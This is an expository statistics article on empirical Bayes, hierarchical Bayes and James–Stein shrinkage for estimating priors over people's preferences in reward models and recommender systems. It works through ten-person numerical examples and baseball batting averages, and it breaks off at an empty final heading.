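# Estimating priors over human preferences from the same data used to update on them

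## Priors over preferences, and three ways to get one

Preference learning uses what people choose, rate or do to estimate what they want. Recommender systems, market research and the training of AI assistants all depend on it. A Bayesian version starts with a prior, a probability distribution over a person's preferences before that person's data count, and uses the data to update the prior into a posterior. Systems very often estimate the prior from the same choices and ratings they then use to update it, a practice that statisticians call empirical Bayes. This practice has been improving estimates for about seventy years, though Bayesian statisticians have objected to it for most of that time.

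### From behaviour to preferences

Much of the data arrives as comparisons: a person sees two answers and picks one. The usual way to connect such picks to preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number, its reward, and turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If answer A has a reward one unit higher than answer B, the person picks A 73% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of three gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predictions. To learn the rewards from data, one searches for the values that make the observed choices most probable.

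Reward models, which are trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs, apply this at scale. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a system from around the time of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI first trained a language model on about 10,000 example answers, mostly written by people, then fitted a reward model to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and finally trained the language model to score well on that reward model. A basic reward model has a single reward function for everybody. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simple case in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. The fitted rewards come out roughly equal and suit neither user.

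Ratings carry more information than picks because they show how much better one answer is. But two people with the same opinion may use a five-point scale differently, so *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) treats each rater as having a personal offset and slope. Demonstrations are the third common kind of data. A person performs the task, and the system either imitates the performance, as in InstructGPT's first step, or looks for the rewards under which that behaviour would have been likely. The second approach, inverse reinforcement learning, requires an assumption about how reliably people do what they prefer.

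Preference data of any kind seldom includes much from each person. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that a model of the whole population can pool every annotator's judgements, while a personalised model has to learn about each user from that user's few judgements. Suppose someone has compared three pairs of answers and picked the briefer one each time. A reward gap of one in favour of brevity would produce that result 39% of the time, and a gap of three would produce it 86% of the time. The fit keeps improving however large the gap gets, so the three choices alone give an estimate of infinite preference for brevity, even though a person with no preference would make the same picks one time in eight. Only a prior keeps the estimate reasonable here, and the prior's shape largely determines the estimate.

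Experiments with language models suggest that a few answers reveal little about a person's preferences. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a personalised reward model given one preference pair per user correctly predicted 59.8% of choices on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, where guessing would get half. Accuracy rose to 64.6% with two pairs and 72.7% with three, but a fourth did not improve it. Some of the remaining errors must come from people's own inconsistency, so the plateau does not mean that three pairs fully reveal a person's tastes.

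### Ten people and one taste

A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Ten people use an assistant. Person i has a true taste θ_i for brief over detailed answers, positive for brief and negative for detailed, which nobody observes. The system sees only y_i, a noisy measurement of θ_i with a standard error of 1, which one can think of as a summary of that person's few answers. Across people, tastes follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance A. The model therefore has two levels:

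θ_i ~ N(m, A)

y_i given θ_i ~ N(θ_i, 1)

The upper line is the prior. Its two numbers, m and A, are the hyperparameters, and A measures how much people differ. For known m and A, Bayes' rule gives the posterior

θ_i given y_i ~ N(m + B(y_i − m), B), where B = A / (A + 1).

This is the form in Bradley Efron's chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, with the measurement variance set to 1. B is the weight on the person's own data. (Some authors use B for the weight on the group, which is 1 − B here.) If people differ a great deal, A is large, B is close to 1 and each estimate stays close to the person's measurement. If people hardly differ, B is close to 0 and everybody gets an estimate near m. Pulling individual estimates toward the group is called shrinkage, and noisier data call for more of it. B is also the posterior variance, so A controls both how far the estimate moves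 and how uncertain it is.

Suppose the ten measurements are −2.3, −1.6, −1.1, −0.5, −0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.7. Their mean is zero and their squares add up to 20. For the last person, measured at 2.7, setting m = 0 and A = 1 gives a weight B of one half, an estimate of 1.35 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. Setting A = 0.25 instead gives an estimate of 0.54 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.45.

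In working systems, θ_i is usually a list of numbers. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes LoRe, a method in which all users share a small set of reward directions and each user has their own weight on each direction. The question about the prior is the same, but in more dimensions.

The model also assumes that the ten people are exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes one from another before we see their data. Lindley and Smith, in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, define this as a prior that stays the same however the labels are reshuffled, so our prior opinion of θ_7 is the same as our prior opinion of θ_4. If this holds for groups of every size, a theorem going back to Bruno de Finetti implies that the θ_i behave like independent draws from a common distribution whose details are themselves uncertain, which is why the model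 has two levels. Exchangeability holds if the people are drawn at random from one population, but Lindley and Smith warn that it doesn't suit every case. In their example, a field trial includes some crop varieties that are controls and others that are experimental, and it would be better to assume exchangeability within each group separately. Likewise, if we knew that three of the ten users were lawyers checking contracts, it would be better to treat them as a separate group.

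### Three sources for the prior

The posterior above needs values for m and A. A developer can fix them in advance, from an earlier survey or by judgement. The prior then doesn't depend on the ten measurements, so the developer uses the data only once. But the guess may be poor. Robbins, in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, accepted that a prior distribution might well exist, but pointed out that the experimenter usually doesn't know it, and that adopting an arbitrary rule for its form doesn't solve that problem.

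Empirical Bayes estimates m and A from the data and then uses the resulting prior to update on those data. The standard tool is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data given the hyperparameters, with the individual preferences averaged out. In the example the averaging is easy, since the variance of a measurement across people is just the variance in taste plus the variance of the noise:

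y_i ~ N(m, A + 1)

With ten people, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is, up to a constant,

−5 log(A + 1) − Σ(y_i − m)² / (2(A + 1)).

It peaks where m equals the average measurement, here 0, and A + 1 equals the average squared distance from that average, here 2, so the estimate of A is 1. (If the average squared distance had been below 1, the estimate would have been 0, because A can't be negative.) Putting these estimates into the formula for known m and A gives the plug-in posterior, which treats the estimated hyperparameters as if they were known. For the person measured at 2.7, it has mean 1.35 and standard deviation 0.71.

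Hierarchical Bayes puts a prior on the hyperparameters too, a hyperprior, and averages over whatever uncertainty about them is left. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, set the two calculations side by side. With η standing for the hyperparameters and y for everybody's data, the hierarchical posterior is

p(θ_i | y) = ∫ p(θ_i | y_i, η) p(η | y) dη,

while the plug-in posterior is p(θ_i | y_i, η̂), with a single estimate η̂ in place of the integral.

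A crude hyperprior can show what the integral does. It fixes m at 0 and makes A equally likely to be 0.25, 1 or 4. The marginal likelihood of the ten measurements changes these probabilities to 30%, 58% and 12%, so ten people leave a good deal of doubt about how much people differ. For the person at 2.7, the three values of A imply estimates of 0.54, 1.35 and 2.16, and their weighted average is 1.20. The posterior standard deviation is 0.84, which includes both the uncertainty within each estimate and the spread among the three.

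| Source of the prior | Hyperparameters used | Estimate for the person at 2.7 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | none | 2.70 | 1.00 |
| Fixed in advance, at a low guess | m = 0, A = 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Empirical Bayes | m = 0, A = 1, both fitted | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | m = 0, A averaged over three values | 1.20 | 0.84 |

Actual systems do not always fit into one row. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), on image generation, models each user's weights as a shared part plus a personal deviation. The shared part is estimated from the users' own comparisons, but the deviations have a normal prior with variance fixed at 1. In the notation of the example, the method fits m and assumes A. It estimates m and the deviations together by maximising one penalised likelihood, without averaging over the deviations, so this is not a marginal likelihood fit in the sense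 above. The paper recommends this version for users who supply only a few pairs, which is when the assumed variance has the most influence.

### Checking stated uncertainty

The four rows of the table show different levels of certainty as well as different estimates, and a system that acts on its estimates needs its stated certainty to be accurate. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it predicts each of a thousand choices with 73% probability, about 730 of those predictions should be correct. Coverage is the fraction of intervals that contain the true value, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals.

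A Bayesian posterior passes these tests if the prior is the distribution that the true parameters come from. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) considers a long run of studies, each with its own true parameter drawn from that distribution. The posterior's stated probabilities then match the frequencies over the run. With any other prior this match is not guaranteed, although the resulting posterior converges with the one from the true prior as the data in each study grow. Three answers per person is far too little data for that. This is a reason to estimate the prior, since a prior fitted to the population should be closer to the true distribution of tastes than a guess would be.

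Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, requires an interval to reach its stated coverage when both the tastes and the measurements vary at random, for every prior in the class under consideration. This is average coverage, and it can hide poor coverage for some people even when the prior is correct. Suppose that m = 0 and A = 1 are exactly right. Then 95% posterior intervals contain the true taste for 95% of people overall, but for more than 99% of those whose true taste is 0 and only about 41% of those whose true taste is 3. People with a true taste of 3 are rare, and shrinkage pulls their estimates toward a group they do not resemble.

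### Where the ideas came from, and the complaint

Robbins coined the term empirical Bayes and set out the idea in 1956. He considered an estimation problem that recurs many times, with a different true value each time, drawn from an unknown distribution. If one knew the earlier true values, one could tabulate them and use the table as the prior. Normally one has only noisy observations, so Robbins asked whether these could be used instead, and for certain kinds of data they can. For example, if counts follow a Poisson distribution, the best estimate for a case with count x is (x + 1) times the probability of observing x + 1, divided by the probability of observing x. One can estimate both probabilities from the earlier counts without working out the prior.

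The other source was *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (Stein, 1956), which studied the estimation of many unknown means at once. It led to the James–Stein estimator, which uses shrinkage and, surprisingly, is guaranteed to lower total error. Stein's argument didn't use priors, and its connection to Robbins's work was not obvious at first. In 1972, Lindley and Smith, working from the Bayesian side, developed three-level models in which the hyperparameters have their own distribution. They also established the term "hyperparameters" in the field, though they believed they had borrowed it from I. J. Good.

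Dennis Lindley also made the best-known gibe against empirical Bayes. In a discussion printed in 1969, which Morris quotes, he remarked that there is "no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian". Polson and colleagues report a harsher version, in which the empirical Bayesian is the only thing worse than a frequentist. It is unclear how broadly the remark applies. Morris (2008), in *Comment*, took it to be aimed mainly at Robbins, who left the form of the prior entirely open. The earlier paper had already suggested that it may apply less to methods that fit only a mean and a variance.

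The technical complaint behind the joke is that empirical Bayes uses the same data twice. A prior is supposed to describe belief before seeing the data, but the empirical Bayesian fits the prior to the data and then computes a posterior as though the prior had come first. In the example, the measurement of 2.7 widens the prior and is then used to update it. The person measured at 2.7 contributes 7.29 of the total squared distance of 20 that set the prior variance, A, to 1. Fitting the prior to the other nine people alone reduces its variance to 0.32, moves its mean to −0.3, and lowers the estimate for that person from 1.35 to 0.43.

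Polson and colleagues add that the answer depends on the method used to estimate the hyperparameters, even when the model and the data are the same. We can reproduce this by dividing the sum of squares by nine instead of ten, as one does to get an unbiased estimate of variance. This raises the estimate of A from 1 to 1.22 and the estimate for the person at 2.7 from 1.35 to about 1.49. They also object that the plug-in posterior ignores the uncertainty in the fitted prior, which they treat as part of the same fault.

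This is not obviously the same fault. Lindley's own remedy, proposed with J. J. Deely in 1981, was to put a hyperprior on the hyperparameters, but the ten measurements still inform the prior and then update it. Efron notes in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* that including a person's own measurement when fitting the prior makes the James–Stein estimate for that person more accurate.

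## How a fitted prior improves estimates of each person

A fitted prior improves estimates because raw measurements are more spread out than the tastes behind them. If the tastes of the ten people in the example have a variance of 1, their measurements have a variance of 2, half of which is noise. Someone measured at 2.7 probably does like brief answers, but noise probably also raised their measurement. Shrinkage removes the part that is likely to be noise, though it is difficult to know how large that part is.

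### The best weight when the prior is known

Set the group mean m to 0 and estimate each taste by multiplying the measurement by some weight w. The error then has two pieces:

w·y_i − θ_i = w(y_i − θ_i) − (1 − w)θ_i

The noise y_i − θ_i is independent of the taste, so the expected squared error, averaged over people and noise, is

w² + (1 − w)²A.

A large weight lets in noise, while a small one removes real differences between people. The error is 1 at w = 1 and A at w = 0. Setting its derivative to zero gives w = A/(A + 1), the weight B from the posterior formula, and the error there is also A/(A + 1). For A = 1, that is half the error at either w = 0 or w = 1. When tastes and noise are both normal, w·y_i with this weight is the posterior mean, so no other rule has a lower average squared error.

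If some people supply more data than others, the weight differs from person to person. It becomes A/(A + V_i), where V_i is the noise variance of person i's measurement. With A = 1, the estimate for a person with V_i = 1 keeps half of their measured distance from the group, while the estimate for a person with ten times as much data keeps 91%.

### Estimating the weight from everybody's measurements

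A developer who doesn't know A can't compute this weight, but the measurements reveal it. Write N for the number of people and S for the sum of the squared measurements. Each measurement has variance A + 1, so S is about N(A + 1), and N/S is a natural estimate of 1/(A + 1), the fraction by which to shrink. It is slightly too high on average, because the average of a reciprocal exceeds the reciprocal of the average. Under the normal model (N − 2)/S has exactly the right average, and using it gives the James–Stein estimator:

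estimate of θ_i = (1 − (N − 2)/S) · y_i

This version shrinks toward zero, or toward any other point chosen in advance. To shrink toward the group's own average ȳ, one measures S around ȳ and replaces N − 2 by N − 3:

estimate of θ_i = ȳ + (1 − (N − 3)/S)(y_i − ȳ)

In the example, ȳ is 0 and S is 20, so James–Stein puts a weight of 1 − 7/20 = 0.65 on a person's own data, and the estimate for the person at 2.7 is 1.76. The plug-in posterior gave 1.35 because fitting A by marginal likelihood is equivalent to replacing the 7 with 10, which lowers the weight to 0.5.

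If S is very small, the formula gives a negative weight, which would turn a taste for brevity into a taste for detail. Efron and Morris (1975) point out in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* that setting the weight to zero in that case lowers the expected error whatever the true values are.

To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that someone could look up the ten true tastes. The ones below are invented.

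| Measurement | True taste | James–Stein estimate | Squared error, raw | Squared error, James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | −1.2 | −1.50 | 1.21 | 0.09 |
| −1.6 | −1.7 | −1.04 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| −1.1 | 0.2 | −0.72 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.20 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.81 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
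| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.76 | 1.96 | 0.21 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | 8.66 | 4.85 |

Shrinkage cuts the total error by 44%. It improves the estimates for seven people and worsens them for three, including the person at −1.6, whose measurement happened to be almost exactly right.

### The theorem and its proof

So far the argument has assumed that tastes come from a normal distribution. In *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), James and Stein proved that the estimator works without this assumption. With three or more people, the estimator that shrinks toward a fixed point has a lower expected total squared error over the noise than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The same holds for the version that shrinks toward the group mean if there are four or more people. With one or two people, no estimator does at least as well as the raw measurements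 for all true values and better for some.

The short proof starts from a piece of algebra that holds for any estimate t_i of θ_i:

(t_i − θ_i)² = (y_i − t_i)² − (y_i − θ_i)² + 2(t_i − θ_i)(y_i − θ_i)

Now add this up over people and average over the noise. The middle term contributes −N, since each measurement has variance 1. The last term becomes twice the sum of the covariances between each estimate and its own measurement. These covariances seem to depend on the unknown θ_i, but integrating by parts against the normal density removes it:

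cov(t_i, y_i) = E[∂t_i/∂y_i]

This is Stein's identity. It replaces the covariance with the estimate's sensitivity to the person's own measurement, which one can calculate from the formula for the estimate. For the James–Stein estimator the first term adds up to (N − 2)²/S and the sensitivities add up to N − (N − 2)²/S. Putting them together gives

expected total error = N − (N − 2)² · E[1/S].

The raw measurements have an expected total error of N. The amount subtracted is positive whenever N is at least 3, and the proof doesn't use a prior.

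The same calculation works if another constant c replaces N − 2 in the estimator. The reduction in expected error is then (2c(N − 2) − c²) · E[1/S], which is positive for any c between 0 and 2(N − 2). Polson and colleagues complain that empirical Bayes answers depend on how one fits the hyperparameters. The choice noticeably changes individual estimates but has little effect on total accuracy. For ten people and shrinkage toward the group mean, the best constant is 7, and any positive constant below 14 improves on the raw measurements. Marginal likelihood uses 10, which achieves 82% of the best reduction, and the unbiased variance estimate uses 9, which achieves 92%.

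Stein's identity also gives an estimate of the total error, N − (N − 2)²/S, which can be computed from the data because it contains no unknowns. *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Stein, 1981) derives an unbiased error estimate of this kind for an arbitrary estimator. For the ten people, with the group mean fitted, the estimate is 10 − 49/20 = 7.55. The actual error in the table was lower, at 4.85, because the invented noise happened to favor the method.

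The gain depends on how much the people really differ. If every true value equals the chosen fixed point, the expected total error is 2, however many people there are. The error rises toward N as the true values move away from that point. The theorem therefore covers very different people, and even unrelated quantities, but the gain in such cases can be too small to notice. James and Stein also state, without proof, that the noise doesn't have to be normal. They say a modified estimator that shrinks less still beats the raw measurements when there are three or more uncorrelated measurements with bounded fourth moments. This matters for preferences because the measurements summarise a handful of choices and are only roughly normal.

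### What it costs not to know the prior

Go back to tastes drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance A. Someone who knew A would have an expected total error of N·A/(A + 1). Estimating the weight with the James–Stein formula adds 2/(A + 1), so the error grows by a factor of

1 + 2/(N·A).

For ten people and A = 1, the factor is 1.2, so the total error is 6 instead of 5. The raw measurements have a total error of 10. For a thousand people, the factor adds 0.2% to the total error. Fitting the group mean as well changes the 2 in the factor to a 3, by a formula in Morris, and raises the added error for ten people to 30%.

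The factor becomes large when people hardly differ, but the added error never exceeds 2 for the whole group, or 3 with a fitted mean, and it occurs where shrinkage reduces error the most. A developer who guesses A instead of fitting it can do far worse. The table gives expected total errors for ten people when the mean is known to be 0, including those for the low guess of A = 0.25 from the earlier example.

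| True value of A | Raw measurements | True prior | Prior fixed at A = 0.25 | James–Stein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 8.4 |

The developer's fixed prior gives the lowest error if the guess behind it is right, and close to the lowest at A = 1. But if people differ much more than the developer expected, it still pulls everyone's estimate toward the middle, and its error is more than twice the error with no prior. The fitted prior adjusts, because widely scattered measurements raise S and reduce the shrinkage.

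### Batting averages

Statisticians were slow to use the method. John Tukey told a meeting in 1972 that it would save no more than ten percent in practical situations. Efron and Morris answered with real data, including the batting averages of 18 major league baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. They used these to predict each player's average over the rest of the season, about 370 more at-bats. They included Roberto Clemente because they expected an unusually good hitter to put shrinkage at a disadvantage. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on either of two dates.

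After a transformation that gives every player the same noise variance, the raw averages had a total squared error of 17.56 and the James–Stein estimates had 5.01. On the original scale of batting averages, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports that the James–Stein error was 0.28 times the raw error. The James–Stein estimate was closer than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson started at .178, was estimated at .244, and went on to hit .316. Clemente started at .400, was estimated at .290, and went on to hit .346, so his raw average was slightly closer.

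The gain was this large because, over 45 at-bats, hitters' averages vary more from chance than from differences in ability. The fitted weight on a player's own record was only 0.21, which corresponds to an A of about 0.26. With that value and 18 players, the error formula gives a ratio of 0.34, not far from the one observed. When people differ by several times the noise, Tukey's ten percent is about right.

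The theorem suited players with equal numbers of at-bats, but people in preference datasets rarely supply equal amounts of data. Morris explains that when the amounts differ, estimators that keep the guarantee for a plain sum of squared errors must shrink the well-measured cases more than the poorly measured ones, a pattern he calls absurd. Practical methods give up the guarantee and use weights of the form A/(A + V_i). Morris reports that shrinkage predicted new data better than the traditional methods in each application he reviews, including incomes in small areas, insurance rates and false alarms at New York fire alarm boxes.

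*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) reports a larger baseball test in which the amount of data varied widely between players. It used the first three months of the 2005 season to predict the remaining months for 567 players with at least 11 at-bats. The comparison counted every player equally and allowed for chance in the later months. The raw averages had the largest error. Predicting the overall average for everyone had 85% of that error, and a version of James–Stein had 53%. A normal prior had 59% when fitted by matching the observed variance, but 90% when fitted by maximum likelihood.

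Brown traces the poor result to a link between ability and amount of data. Better hitters get more at-bats, and maximum likelihood gives most weight to the players with many at-bats, whose averages lie close together. It therefore estimated too small an A and shrank the estimates too much. A preference system could make the same mistake if its heaviest users have more similar tastes than its occasional ones. The constants in the ten-person example differ only slightly, but that depends on everyone having about the same amount of data.

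### Why using a person's own measurement twice can help

Each James–Stein estimate uses the person's own measurement twice, once in S and again as the number to shrink. Efron remarks that this double use improves accuracy, and the ten-person model shows by how much. Suppose that m is known to be 0 and A is 1. If the system fits each person's weight from the other nine people, using the same unbiased formula, the expected total error is 7.0, compared with 6.0 when each person's own measurement also counts toward S. Even with the best possible constant for the nine-person fit, the error is 6.4.

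A mistake in the weight does the most damage to estimates for people far from the group, because it multiplies their distance. Their measurements also give the most information about how much people differ. For the person at 2.7, the other nine measurements have a sum of squares, S, of 12.71. Fitting the weight from those nine alone gives an estimate of 1.21, and including the 2.7 gives 1.62. If the same person had measured at 6, the nine-person fit would keep only 45% of the distance and give an estimate of 2.7. Including the 6 raises S to nearly 49 and the estimate to 5.0. The extreme measurement is evidence that the prior was too narrow, and the nine-person fit leaves it out.

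A fully Bayesian calculation uses this evidence without counting anything twice. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) proves that the Bayesian estimate for a person always has a leave-one-out form: the other people's data determine an average prior, and the person's own measurement enters only when updating it. This doesn't discard the information in an extreme measurement. In the earlier example with the crude hyperprior, the other nine people's data give probabilities of about 53%, 43% and 5% for A being 0.25, 1 and 4. An ordinary Bayesian update on the measurement of 2.7 then gives the probabilities found before. The surprising measurement can shift belief toward wide distributions of taste because the average prior keeps some probability on them, which a single value of A fitted to the other nine people would not allow.

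So reusing the data is not a fault in itself when the aim is a good point estimate, at least for a prior with one or two fitted numbers. A very flexible prior is riskier. If a prior of any shape is allowed and is fitted by maximum likelihood to data from only one person, all its probability falls on that person's measurement, and the "shrunken" estimate equals the raw one. With more people the problem is less extreme, but *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* cites evidence that leaving a person out improves such fits in some settings.

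The purpose of the estimate also matters. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies James–Stein shrinkage to training language models on problems with checkable answers. The training compares each answer's reward with the model's average reward on that problem, which in the paper's mathematics experiments comes from only four answers. Shrinking that average toward the average over all problems in the batch makes the training updates less noisy. The accuracy of the average matters here only as a means to better updates, and each answer's own reward has to be left out of the average it is compared with, because including it would bias the update.

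### Total error and individual people

The James–Stein theorem guarantees a lower total expected error, but the expected error for some people can still rise. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (2026), which uses past experiments to help estimate one quantity, notes that the guarantee doesn't extend to any specific quantity. Shrinkage can make the estimate for a person with very unusual tastes much worse, with an expected error up to N/4 times that of the raw measurement, according to Efron and Morris.

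If people are random draws from the prior, everybody has the same expected gain before the draw. In the ten-person example with a fitted mean and A = 1, each person's expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.65. That average is little assurance to a user whose tastes are already fixed. According to Morris, the guarantee also fails once one person's errors count for even twice the average of everybody else's, as they might if one user relied on the system for medical decisions and the rest for restaurant tips.

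The theorem also doesn't cover the uncertainty a system states for its estimates. A system could attach a margin of 0.1 or 10 to every estimate in the table of ten people without changing the squared errors. In 1983, more than twenty years after the proof, Morris still complained that Stein's estimator had no accepted measure of its error or confidence interval.

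## Why a fitted prior makes a system too sure

A fitted prior can give good estimates but understate their uncertainty. In the ten-person example, the plug-in posterior has a standard deviation of 0.71 for everyone, and over many repetitions its 95% intervals contain the true taste much less than 95% of the time. People usually explain this by saying that the system used its data twice, which can mean either counting a person's answers more than once or treating an estimated prior as known. The second mistake causes most of the trouble with fitted priors, and it can happen even when no data are used twice.

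### Counting the same answers twice

Literal double counting happens when a system uses its posterior over a person's preferences as the prior for another update on the same data. Suppose an assistant stores a profile of each user and updates it every night on the user's whole history, starting from the previous night's profile. Each update then counts all the earlier answers again.

The effect of using y twice is easy to calculate when the prior is exactly right. Let m = 0 and A = 1, with a noise variance of 1. For normal distributions, Bayes' rule adds precisions (one divided by the variance). The prior and the measurement each have a precision of 1, so the correct posterior has a precision of 2, a variance of 1/2 and a mean of y/2. Using y again raises the precision to 3, which lowers the stated variance to 1/3 and moves the mean to 2y/3. For the person measured at 2.7, the estimate rises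 from 1.35 to 1.80 and its stated standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.58.

The expected squared error, w² + (1 − w)²A, is 5/9 at w = 2/3, so it rises from 0.50 to 0.56 while the stated variance falls from 0.50 to 0.33. A nominal 95% interval then covers the true taste about 87% of the time. After ten passes through the same measurement, it covers the true taste 48% of the time. With further passes, the estimate approaches the raw measurement and its stated uncertainty approaches zero.

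### Treating a fitted prior as known

In that example the developer knew the hyperparameters. When they have to be estimated, the law of total variance splits a person's posterior variance into two parts. With η for the hyperparameters and y for everybody's data,

Var(θ_i | y) = E[ Var(θ_i | y_i, η) | y ] + Var( E[θ_i | y_i, η] | y ).

Uncertainty about a person's preferences has two parts. The first is the uncertainty that would remain if the prior's hyperparameters were known, averaged over their plausible values. The second is how much the estimate of that person's preferences varies across those values. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* points out that a plug-in posterior omits the second part because it uses a single value.

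The crude hyperprior from the earlier example, which allows A to be 0.25, 1 or 4, shows the size of the two parts. For the person at 2.7, the three values of A give posterior variances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.45 when weighted by their probabilities. The variance among the three estimates is 0.25, so the total variance is 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the plug-in posterior. For someone measured at 0.3, the three estimates are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.24, so the variance among them is only 0.003 and the plug-in variance is, if anything, slightly too large. The variance among the estimates, which the plug-in posterior omits, grows with the square of a person's distance from the group because the weight multiplies that distance.

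Ten measurements give little information about A. The marginal likelihood peaks at A = 1, but A = 0 still has about a fifth of the peak likelihood, and the usual 95% likelihood range runs from 0 to 4.6. Over that range, the weight on a person's own data goes from 0 to 0.82, but the plug-in posterior uses a weight of 0.5 as though it were certain.

An experiment on reaction times shows the same imprecision in real data. Ten subjects performed a task under seven conditions, and the experimenters repeated the whole procedure ten times. Van der Merwe, Groenewald and van der Merwe (1988), in *Approximated Bayes and Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, analysed each repetition separately and got weights on a subject's own data from 0.36 to 0.86. Changes in the estimated noise account for some of that range, but the implied variance between subjects still differs more than fourfold, even though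 the subjects were the same each time.

The same paper derives the exact hierarchical posterior for the 18 baseball players, with flat hyperpriors on the mean and variance of ability. Its variance formula has a separate term for each source of uncertainty. For Roberto Clemente, who started far above the others, 66% of the posterior variance would remain if the hyperparameters were known. Another 8% comes from not knowing the group mean and 26% from not knowing the weight. An interval based on the first term alone would be 19% too short for Clemente and 5% too short for a player near the group average.

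The difference happens to matter for Thurman Munson, whose average over the rest of the season was .318 on the transformed scale of the analysis. Keeping only the first term gives a 95% interval of .163 to .310, which excludes that average. Morris includes the other two terms approximately and gets an interval of .152 to .320, which contains it.

### Fitting the prior to other people

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* considers a new person who arrives after the system has fitted its prior to N others. The plug-in interval for that person is still too short, so reusing a person's data is not the cause of the overconfidence.

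Suppose an eleventh user joins the ten in the example and also measures at 2.7. The ten earlier measurements have a sum of squares of 20, so the unbiased estimate of the weight is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. This gives an estimate of 1.62 and a plug-in variance of 0.6. Efron's more accurate formula for the variance, with B̂ as the estimated weight and y as the new measurement, is

B̂ + (2 / (N − 2)) · [y(1 − B̂)]².

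The second term adds 0.29 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation from 0.77 to 0.94. The eleventh measurement had no influence on the prior. The extra uncertainty comes from the ten people whose measurements were used to fit it, since another ten could easily have produced a different weight.

Suppose the true A is 1 and the mean is known to be 0. We fit A to ten people by marginal likelihood and construct a plug-in 95% interval for an eleventh person's taste. Averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, the interval contains the true taste about 79% of the time. Average coverage is also about 79% for a person among the ten, whose own measurement helped to fit the prior. In this case, leaving people out of the data used to fit their prior therefore barely improves coverage.

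Polson and colleagues argue that making the prior depend on the data causes the inference to ignore the variability in the hyperparameters. The eleventh user is a counterexample to at least this part of their complaint. The defect comes from settling on one value when several are plausible, wherever that value came from. A prior guessed in advance has the same defect if the developer isn't sure of the guess.

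### Why hierarchical Bayes counts each answer once

Hierarchical Bayes also learns the prior from the data, and it looks at first as if it uses a person's answers twice. It averages p(θ_i | y_i, η) over p(η | y), and the measurement y_i appears in both factors. To see what happens to it, expand each factor with Bayes' rule, writing y_−i for everyone else's data:

p(θ_i | y_i, η) = p(y_i | θ_i) p(θ_i | η) / p(y_i | η)

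p(η | y) ∝ p(η | y_−i) p(y_i | η)

On multiplying these, the term p(y_i | η) cancels, which leaves

p(θ_i | y) ∝ p(y_i | θ_i) ∫ p(θ_i | η) p(η | y_−i) dη.

This is the leave-one-out form from the previous section, in which the person's own measurement appears only once. The cancellation works because each factor is a piece of one joint posterior over the hyperparameters and all the tastes,

p(η) × Π_j p(θ_j | η) p(y_j | θ_j),

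in which every measurement has exactly one factor. Asking this distribution about A and then about person i is asking for two features of the same object. *Rejoinder* (2008), from a debate about how to check hierarchical models, makes the point with a homelier case: computing the mean and the variance of one posterior doesn't use the data twice.

So learning a prior from the data need not mean using the data twice. The plug-in posterior, however, does use y_i twice, once in the likelihood and again in the fitted value η̂, and nothing cancels the second use. But one person's influence on η̂ shrinks as the group grows, and in the ten-person example it barely affects coverage.

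The cancellation also applies only to calculating the posterior. Developers can still use the data twice afterwards, for example by checking a fitted model's predictions against the choices it was fitted to. *Rejoinder* distinguishes the two mistakes here as well. Posterior predictive checks, which compare the data with the fitted model's predictions, use the data twice. Plug-in checks do that and also ignore the uncertainty in the estimates.

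I. J. Good regarded empirical Bayes as an approximation to hierarchical Bayes, and Polson and colleagues agree. If the hyperprior is nearly flat, the value that maximises the marginal likelihood is close to the peak of the posterior for the hyperparameters. Replacing the whole posterior with its peak loses little when the peak is sharp. With a thousand people instead of ten, and the same average squared measurement of 2, the plausible range for A would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.2 and the weight would lie between about 0.45 and 0.54, so accounting for the remaining uncertainty in A would not change anyone's interval much.

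### When the fitted prior collapses

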